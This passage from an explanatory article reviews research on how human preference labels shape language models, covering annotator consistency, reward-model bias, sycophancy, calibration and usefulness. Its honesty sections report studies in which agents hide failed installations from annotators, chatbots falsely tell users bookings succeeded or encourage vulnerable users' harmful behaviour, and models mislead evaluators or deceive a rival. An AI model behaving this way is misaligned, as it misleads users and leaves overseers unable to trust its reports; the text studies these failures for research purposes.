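inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of that person's ratings

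One study split its annotators into two halves at the median for consistency. It repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether the request was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11.

The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 requests is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on only 17 requests, or 11.3%.

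The consistent half also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13.19 points. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But their measure may also penalise careful judgement. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 90 counts as perfectly consistent, because their ratings don't vary within that theme. Someone who rates a request for prevention advice at 10 and a request for methods at 95 has a high variance, although the two requests deserve different ratings. Filtering by this measure could therefore favour people who judge by topic alone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

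### Social bias

Annotators who see one pair of responses at a time are unlikely to notice stereotyping. A response that calls a nurse "she" may be acceptable on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when a model does so in nearly every response.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained by direct preference optimisation. One of the tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which scored highly on the original RewardBench, preferred the continuation that contradicted the stereotype. The percentages are converted from the reported log-odds.

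| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure is almost neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational ones. None significantly preferred the reverse in either category.

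Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared these results with RewardBench scores for the 24 models that had them. Models with higher benchmark scores were better at recognising safe responses in a separate test (a correlation of 0.67). They also avoided stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more often. For gender the correlation was −0.37 and not statistically significant, so a higher score did not reliably indicate less gender bias.

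Even the correlations between benchmark score and race and religion bias disappeared when the researchers compared models only within the same family of language models. The starting model may therefore explain more than the preference training does, and the results don't show which stereotypes human annotators prefer.

Even two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. On WinoGender, which changes only the pronouns in a sentence, ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female versions. On StereoSet, it preferred gender stereotypes more strongly than any of the other four models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail. Prompt wording also affects results, since adding an explicit instruction to the WinoGender prompts changed between 9% and 32% of these five models' choices.

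### Putting the standard in writing

Because votes mix several standards, developers often collect separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests, the reward model trained only on harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score on far fewer jailbreak prompts than the model trained on both kinds of label. Developers still have to decide how much weight to give the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

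Rule-based scoring makes more of that decision explicit. Developers break a safety policy into short statements, such as "the response gives steps for bypassing a safety system" or "the refusal lectures the user". A language model checks which statements are true of a response, and the total score is

total = r + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

where r is the reward model's score, each f is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, and each w is a weight set by the developer or fitted to examples. In the reactor example, the dangerous response led by 0.24 points. If bypassing a safety system costs 3 points, it now trails by 2.76. The developer can change the rule without collecting new votes, but the rule has no effect if the language model fails to recognise the dangerous steps.

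In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2022, a language model replaces the human who judges harmlessness. The model compares responses according to a list of written principles, and its choices become the preference labels. Outsiders can read the standards in Anthropic's published constitution.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested how an explicit instruction changes the way five reward models score pairs of similar everyday actions, one morally acceptable and one not. With a fixed question that didn't spell out the task, the models scored the acceptable action higher in 39.4% to 89.3% of pairs, depending on the model. With an explicit instruction, the range was 95.9% to 99.6%. One model with 70 billion parameters rose from 39.4% to 99.6%, so it could evidently distinguish the actions but had not been scoring them on that basis. The test concerns everyday morality and how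 models score text, so it doesn't show that training on written rules produces a safer chatbot.

The main objection to rules is that they move the value judgement to whoever writes them. In Movva and colleagues' relabelling, for example, the researchers decided that the refusals should win and measured the improvement on a benchmark whose safety answers also came from written rubrics. The rise from 8.9% to 46.2% therefore shows closer agreement with those rubrics. The user who wanted the plane-crash interview might reasonably think the original vote was right.

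Asking the public to choose the rules would help only partly. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. People might also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", although the two mean nearly the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing each principle in several wordings and asking people to make concrete trade-offs between principles.

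Collecting votes still relies on the developer's judgement, because the developer chooses the annotators and writes their instructions. In HH-RLHF, the developer also decided how many comparisons should be about harmlessness, and that decision shaped the labels as much as a rule would have. People outside the company can see the judgement in a published rule and argue with it, whereas a preference label records only which response the annotator preferred.

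## Honesty

Suppose two language models both write "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." One has learned the date and is being honest, while the other is presenting a guess as a fact. Because the words are identical, an annotator has no basis for choosing between them, and a reward model has to give them the same score no matter how many labels are collected.

Labels can still affect honesty indirectly. If annotators reliably pick true statements and the model's information is mostly correct, training on the labels pushes the model towards stating what it believes. But if most annotators wrongly believe that a canal opened in 1896, a model that has learned the right date can raise its score by giving the wrong one. A model that has mistakenly learned 1896 gets the same score for the same answer, so the labels reward a lie and a sincere mistake equally.

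Because annotators can't see beliefs, researchers have mostly studied visible traits that tend to go with honesty. The two best-studied are admitting uncertainty and being willing to disagree with the user.

### Admitting uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) finds that the human annotators of RLHF datasets are biased against uncertain language, which makes the trained models reluctant to use it. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowd workers noticed fewer errors in assertive responses. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were also biased against uncertain language, even when the answer was wrong.

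An annotator can reasonably prefer the direct answer, because it is more useful if correct and the annotator can't tell whether the model was unsure. The harm comes from training a model with a uniform penalty for hedging. If hedging lowers the score by 0.4 points whether the answer is right or wrong, the model scores best by never hedging, whether it is 55% or 99% sure.

To make hedging pay only when it is warranted, the reward has to depend on whether the answer was correct. One way is to have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1 and to subtract the Brier penalty

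(c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A model that is right 70% of the time and says so has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it claims certainty, the expected penalty is 0.30. No other stated confidence does better than 0.7, and a rule with this property is known as a proper scoring rule.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that a reward combining correctness with a bounded proper scoring rule yields predictions that are accurate and well calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the paper's experiments, training with this reward improved calibration, while rewarding correctness alone made it worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three small models.

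*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) outlines a penalty of |c − y|, without the square, where c is the probability the model gives to its chosen option. The model that is right 70% of the time then has an expected penalty of 0.42 if c is 0.7, but only 0.30 if c is 1, so the penalty would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Both versions need y, which a preference label doesn't record, and according to the paper, correct answers are usually unavailable for open-ended tasks.

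Reward models' scores can carry some information about when confidence is justified. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the worst. Removing the directions for confidence from the models' internal representations raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's preference for confidence had apparently been partly justified.

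Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would only partly discourage confident guessing, because it would judge an answer by what it has learned itself. If it has learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, it will give a confident answer of 1869 a high score even when the language model was guessing.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. People and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

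Later experiments with users mostly had similar results. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an AI with an objective persona got an average satisfaction rating of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified AI, which was already quite sycophantic. Trust was also lower, at 3.73 compared with 4.26.

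People don't seem to choose a sycophantic AI because they think its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

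Obvious flattery may do worse than subtle agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic, and they noticed the increase in sycophancy. They found neutral or affirmative responses warmer than critical ones, but in most conditions they found sycophantic responses less warm than the neutral or affirmative ones. If warmth influences votes, preference data could discourage gushing praise while still rewarding quiet agreement with a mistake.

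*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally analyzes how such preferences change a trained model. It considers prompts that express a false belief and divides the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the average gap in score between the two groups equals the average log-odds that an endorsing response is preferred to a correcting one.

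Because this is an average of log-odds, endorsement can win most pairs and still get the lower score. Suppose endorsing responses win 55% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher. A few pairs where annotators strongly reject an error can therefore outweigh many where they mildly prefer agreement.

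Training then magnifies whichever gap the reward model has learned. In the simplest case, every endorsing response scores g points more than every correcting one. If the original model endorses the false belief in a share p of its responses, the trained model does so in a share

p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the training. With g = 0.5 and β = 4, a model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time ends up doing so 65% of the time. If it started at 1%, it reaches only about 7%. A model that almost never goes along with a mistake gives the training little to amplify.

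Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour responses that endorse a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions containing a mistake, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Many public reward models were trained partly on AI labels, so these percentages don't measure the bias of human annotators.

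Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a misconception tends to prefer an answer that repeats it. Arena's users judge answers to their own prompts, while InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's. Comparing labels from prompt writers and other annotators on the same prompts would test the conjecture.

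It isn't settled how much sycophancy comes from preference data, which is the usual explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines where in training sycophancy emerges, with separate tests for abandoning a correct answer under pressure, mirroring the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. These behaviours may have different causes, but Shapira and colleagues' formula applies wherever the original tendency came from.

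### Failures the annotator can't see

Language models increasingly act as agents that run commands and use other software, and the annotator may see only part of what they did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what labels reward in this situation. In its main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The annotator sees only a log, and the agent can run the CUDA installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log.

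If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. The annotator considers a hidden failure possible with probability p and judges the log by its average value. In Lang and colleagues' example, stopping is worth 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −4 − r, where r is how much the annotator would mind the concealment. The ambiguous log therefore looks as if it is worth

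1 − p(5 + r)

The table uses r = 5 and two levels of suspicion.

| What the agent did | True value | Apparent value, p = 20% | Apparent value, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed the drivers and stopped | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Failed to install CUDA, error shown | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA, error hidden | −9 | −1 | −5 |
| Installed CUDA | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At 20% suspicion, the hidden failure looks three points better than the visible one. If annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the hidden failure in about 95% of comparisons, although it is the worst outcome in the table. They reason correctly from what they can see, and would object strongly to the concealment if they knew about it.

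More suspicion removes the incentive to hide errors, but it can also teach the agent to attempt things that will probably fail. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in five. Trying it is then worth 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 4 = −1 on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers. At 60% suspicion, however, stopping appears to be worth −5 because it looks as if the agent may have hidden something, so the agent learns to attempt the installation anyway.

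Lang and colleagues prove that an agent whose behaviour looks best but isn't must have at least one of two problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the truly best behaviour doesn't look equally good. The agent's behaviour then looks better than the best behaviour but has a lower true value, so the annotator must overestimate it more than the best behaviour (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

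A developer who knew exactly what the annotator suspected could sometimes correct for part of this. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the annotator would mind that setting. In four small simulations, allowing for the annotator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, and the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

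Deception in this sense requires only that the annotator's false impressions raise the agent's score. The labels reward the hidden failure whether or not the agent has beliefs or intentions.

### A disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people by comparing each model before and after RLHF. On QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer and supporting argument. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they had ten minutes and could run the code.

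| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row shows an increase of 24.1 percentage points, and the last an increase of 18.3. Evaluators approved more of the models' answers overall, but barely more of the answers were correct. After RLHF, the language model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence for them. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

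In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the original paper's code. In the QuALITY experiments, the reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't check an answer against it. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, which they estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

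Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with the full passage, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose during RLHF from about 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found no support for the original claim. However, they didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they changed several things at once. When they used a shortened passage with the new model and prompts, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

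Wen and colleagues replied that they left out the passage deliberately, since a real annotator with little time can't check a long text either. But a hurried annotator can still look up a sentence or two, while this reward model had no access to the passage. The QuALITY results are better evidence about rewards given without access to the relevant facts, much like those from Lang and colleagues' annotator, than about ordinary RLHF.

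The programming result still stands, but it is weaker than it looks. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment, and they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, which could have encouraged strange code. The reward also came from two easy tests, chosen to imitate how evaluators check programs, rather than from human preferences. The result shows that training against a shallow check can produce programs that fool people who rely on similar checks.

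The disputed training doesn't affect the figures from before RLHF. Evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers on QuALITY when they had three minutes, and about 30% of the wrong programs when they had ten. Labels collected under these conditions would often reward a false claim of success. It is unknown how much a well-built RLHF process would exploit these mistakes.

### Feedback from the people being answered

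The evidence is stronger for feedback from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened its main reward signal. Users rate one response at a time, but as with Arena votes, the rater is the person who asked the question.

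*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated such training with language models playing the users. In one test, a chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another language model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

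In another test, the simulated users talked about personal problems, and some of them gave positive ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them in harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour. It still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so its ratings from the other 98% didn't suffer. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

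The simulated users' reactions came from the researchers' own assumptions, so the results can't show how often this would happen with real people. The results also don't carry over directly to paid annotation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. HH-RLHF is a partial exception because its annotators conversed with the model and could reveal things about themselves.

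### Other ways to check honesty

One check is to ask a model the same question in different circumstances. If it answers 1869 when asked neutrally but 1896 when the user suggests that year, at least one answer probably doesn't reflect what it has learned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models changed 46% of their answers to classification tasks when asked only "are you sure?" But changing an answer can be a reasonable response to new information. The SycoDrift test in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore records whether each user's claim is valid, so that agreeing with a correct user doesn't count as sycophancy.

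*Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that measured sycophancy changes substantially when users phrase their input as a question instead of an assertion. A model can pass a sycophancy test by being consistently dishonest, or by repeating a falsehood it has learned as true.

Testing is easier when the researcher knows what information the model has. In the booking simulation, the error message was part of the model's input, so a researcher can find the false claim by comparing that message with what the chatbot told the user. Developers can check an agent's claims in the same way against the full record of its commands and their results. This method works for claims about what the agent did or saw, but not for claims based on its training, such as the date of the canal.

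Researchers have tried to detect knowledge of that kind with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the model as it works. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF model. That model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, in which case it was not lying.

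A probe can also fail because of the examples used to train it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, until it always gave the rival false answers, then fitted probes to recover the true value. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

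A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 when tested on the rival, so it was almost perfectly wrong. The model still represented the true value, though, because a probe fitted on conversations with both scored 1.000 on the same test.

The first probe failed because it was trained on conversations with the ally, where the true value and the answer the model was supposed to give are always the same. Those examples couldn't determine which of the two the probe should track, and with the rival the two are opposites. The same problem arises in preference data when correct answers and valid reasoning always occur together. In another test, two probes were perfect on new conversations with the ally but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival, so testing a probe on honest answers doesn't show how it will perform on dishonest ones.

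The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. It may also have been reading a stored copy of the value in the prompt. When models had to work out the value, none of the versions Jayabahu tested deceived the rival reliably, so the experiment couldn't show whether a probe would work there. To fit such a probe for an ordinary chatbot, a developer would need examples of false answers to questions on which the model has the right information. Someone would have to establish, without relying on the probe, that the model has that information.

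## Usefulness

Suppose a visitor to Cairo asks a chatbot to plan a day trip to the Suez Canal. One response describes a morning train, a canal museum and lunch with a view of the ships. The other is a plain list of bus times, with a warning that the museum closes on some days. The visitor immediately votes for the first response, and the next day finds the museum shut.

The vote accurately recorded how satisfied the visitor was on reading the two answers. Whether the chosen answer served the visitor's purpose depended on what happened later. The visitor presumably expected the trip to go well, so the vote also reflected a prediction of those later events. Comparisons can therefore capture later benefit, but only as well as people can predict it.

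### Preferred plans and successful plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions directly. In the study, 126 people answered 300 school mathematics and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. For each question, a user saw two plans, picked the one that seemed more likely to help, and then received one of the two at random. Users had three minutes to answer, with a calculator or a web search. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was right and how long correct answers took, and combined these into a helpfulness score that adjusts for each user's skill.

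The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. Six reward models did about as badly, picking the more helpful plan 51% to 60% of the time, though they agreed with the users' preferences somewhat more often.

In one question, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game, and users had to find how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most users preferred a plan that worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end, but only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer on their first try. The other plan found the points per game (23), subtracted 14 for the other shots and divided the remaining 9 by 3. Everyone who followed it got the right answer on their first try. Both plans are correct, but the second keeps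 the numbers small.

The percentages probably understate people's foresight a little. Each plan had only about seven users, so the study must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. But a simpler check gave the same result. The researchers assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who received the plan they had chosen with people who received the one they had rejected, and the two groups were about equally fast and accurate. This also counts against the idea that each user chose the plan that suited them personally.

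Users tended to prefer shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans helped with trivia, but otherwise these features predicted preferences much better than they predicted success. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and by a language model, and most involved a correct step carried out badly. Checking the plans for errors would not have prevented those failures.

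The researchers had checked the plans by hand, so both plans for a question were usually reasonable. People might be much better at telling a workable plan from a hopeless one.

An older study, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap among programmers. It gave 243 participants 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could, alone or with one of seven language models. Some models suggested code as the programmer typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The table shows the three model types that came in both forms. Programmers working alone took about 400 seconds per task.

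| Model type | Change in time per task | Typed-code suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | −64 seconds | 5% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | +10 seconds | 9% |

Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often as the larger CodeLlama's, although the two models saved similar amounts of time. They also accepted the smaller CodeLlama's suggestions more often than the larger one's, but that difference could be due to chance. Of the three models, only GPT-3.5 changed the time programmers took by a statistically significant amount. Each programmer worked with only one model, so accepting a suggestion wasn't a pairwise vote.

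Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the time results. Survival after as little as a minute was a better signal than acceptance.

### Feedback after the outcome

If people are bad at predicting a response's consequences, a developer can ask for their preference after they know what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on such hindsight feedback. They simulated the outcomes because collecting real ones would be slow and could harm people.

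The main setting is a shop where the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. One chatbot admits this, and the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. Another falsely says that a certain model has 8K. The customer is 90% sure that this is true, and values a television with 8K at 0.8 and one without it at −1, so the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62. If customers choose between the chatbots according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these values as scores, they prefer the false answer in 65% of comparisons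 before the purchase and in 27% once they know that the television lacks 8K.

A chatbot can raise its immediate score by making the customer too optimistic, but this gains it nothing if the customer judges it after the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes also remove this incentive, even when they are inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulation.

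In training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and supplied the preference labels. When the simulated customer gave immediate feedback, its satisfaction with the chatbot rose, but the actual value of its decisions fell below zero. Both rose when it gave feedback in hindsight. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
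|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so those ratings alone gave developers no reason to prefer either. The early ratings correlated with the value of the decision only for the chatbot trained on hindsight. How well satisfaction predicts benefit therefore depends on the chatbot as well as on the people.

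The shop is easy to simulate because its products have listed features and the customer has one clear requirement. To simulate the trip to the canal, a language model would need accurate information about the museum's opening days. Without that information, hindsight feedback would remove the incentive to oversell the trip but wouldn't train the chatbot to check the timetable.

### Style as a bias or a help

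Style can make an answer more useful, although researchers often treat a preference for a certain style as a bias. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human a response sounds by comparing the probability a language model assigns it after "he said" or "she said" with the probability after "it said". Across preference datasets that included HH-RLHF, PRISM and Arena votes, the preferred responses sounded less human. Participants in a smaller study objected to pleasantries such as "happy to help" because they felt these made answers longer and less informative.

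Annotators may also like text they recognise as artificial. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared a language model's answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the model's answer less likely to be human-written in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions on the same screen may have affected the results.

Sites that rank models by votes have to decide what to do about style. In 2024, Arena's researchers introduced an adjustment for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It extends the Bradley–Terry model:

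P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + ...)

Each β is the strength of a language model, each Δ is the difference between the two responses on one style feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the log-odds. Ranking the models by β estimates how they would rank if their responses had the same length and formatting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a broader version to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used 137,293 votes in French and added measures of language, including vocabulary variety (the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window). The table shows how the odds of winning change when a response's lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. All estimates control for which model wrote each response.

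| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The effects shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more bold text and lists, so the regression splits the effect among these features. Vocabulary variety is almost unrelated to length, so its estimate is more stable, though it may partly reflect technical terms. The effects on any one vote are small. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to about 52.6%.

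Small effects can still change a model's rank a lot when many models have similar scores. With the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th there before adjustment and 1st after it.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusted rankings agree better with tests that don't involve votes. Among the 38 models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the index's rank correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The differences were within the margin of error, and GPT-5.3 wasn't among the 38. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the adjusted ranking tracked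 capability better, and a capable model can still write answers that are hard to use.

The regression also can't determine whether headings helped readers or merely pleased them, because the votes would be the same either way. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and its responses are one standard deviation higher in headings. If γ for headings is 0.2, the adjustment lowers its predicted win rate to 55%. That figure is fairer if voters like headings only because they make a response look thorough. But if headings help people find the bus times, 60% was right and the adjustment penalises the model for writing clearer answers.

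Some evidence supports each interpretation. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. On the other hand, the effect of bold text on votes fell from +15.8% in conversations with a single user message to +3.1% in longer ones. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do, but people who continue a conversation may also differ from those who stop.

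The researchers propose giving voters the same content with randomly varied formatting. This would show whether formatting changes votes, but not whether it helps readers, since headings could win votes by being useful or merely attractive. To find out, the experimenters would also have to measure whether people used the answer successfully, for instance to find the right bus, much as Balepur and colleagues measured success with plans.

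### One score for different readers

An accurate measure of what most people like can still lead to answers that suit few of them. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, 60% prefer plain text and 60% prefer a formal tone, and these tastes are independent. A reward model trained on all their votes scores short, formal answers in plain text highest, but only 0.6³, or about 22%, of users want all three.

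One remedy is to learn each user's taste from their own ratings, but most people give too few. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 participants in PRISM, who had rated responses from 1 to 100 in a median of six conversations each. On average, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded it less. Yet adding personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's pooled ratings.

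More data from the same people may not help much either. *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on pooled ones.

Users can also state what they want, but the reward model then has to apply it, which may be hard when the statement is broad. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Those who put more weight on a quality tended to favour models that other participants had found strong on it. But they gave little or no extra credit for the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent these qualities, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. A request for shorter answers is much easier to translate into a text feature.

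Reward models often fail to pick the answer that suits a request, even when the request is specific. For *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four answers in different styles to each question, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The highest accuracy among 24 reward models and LLM judges was 70.0% for choosing the more suitable of two answers and 49.3% for choosing among all four, where guessing would get 25%.

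Rewording the request often changed the ranking. Across three wordings of the same request, the Skywork reward model with the highest pairwise score ranked the four answers in the same order only 58% of the time. Language models wrote all the text, so requests from real users might produce different results, as Zhou and Li acknowledge.

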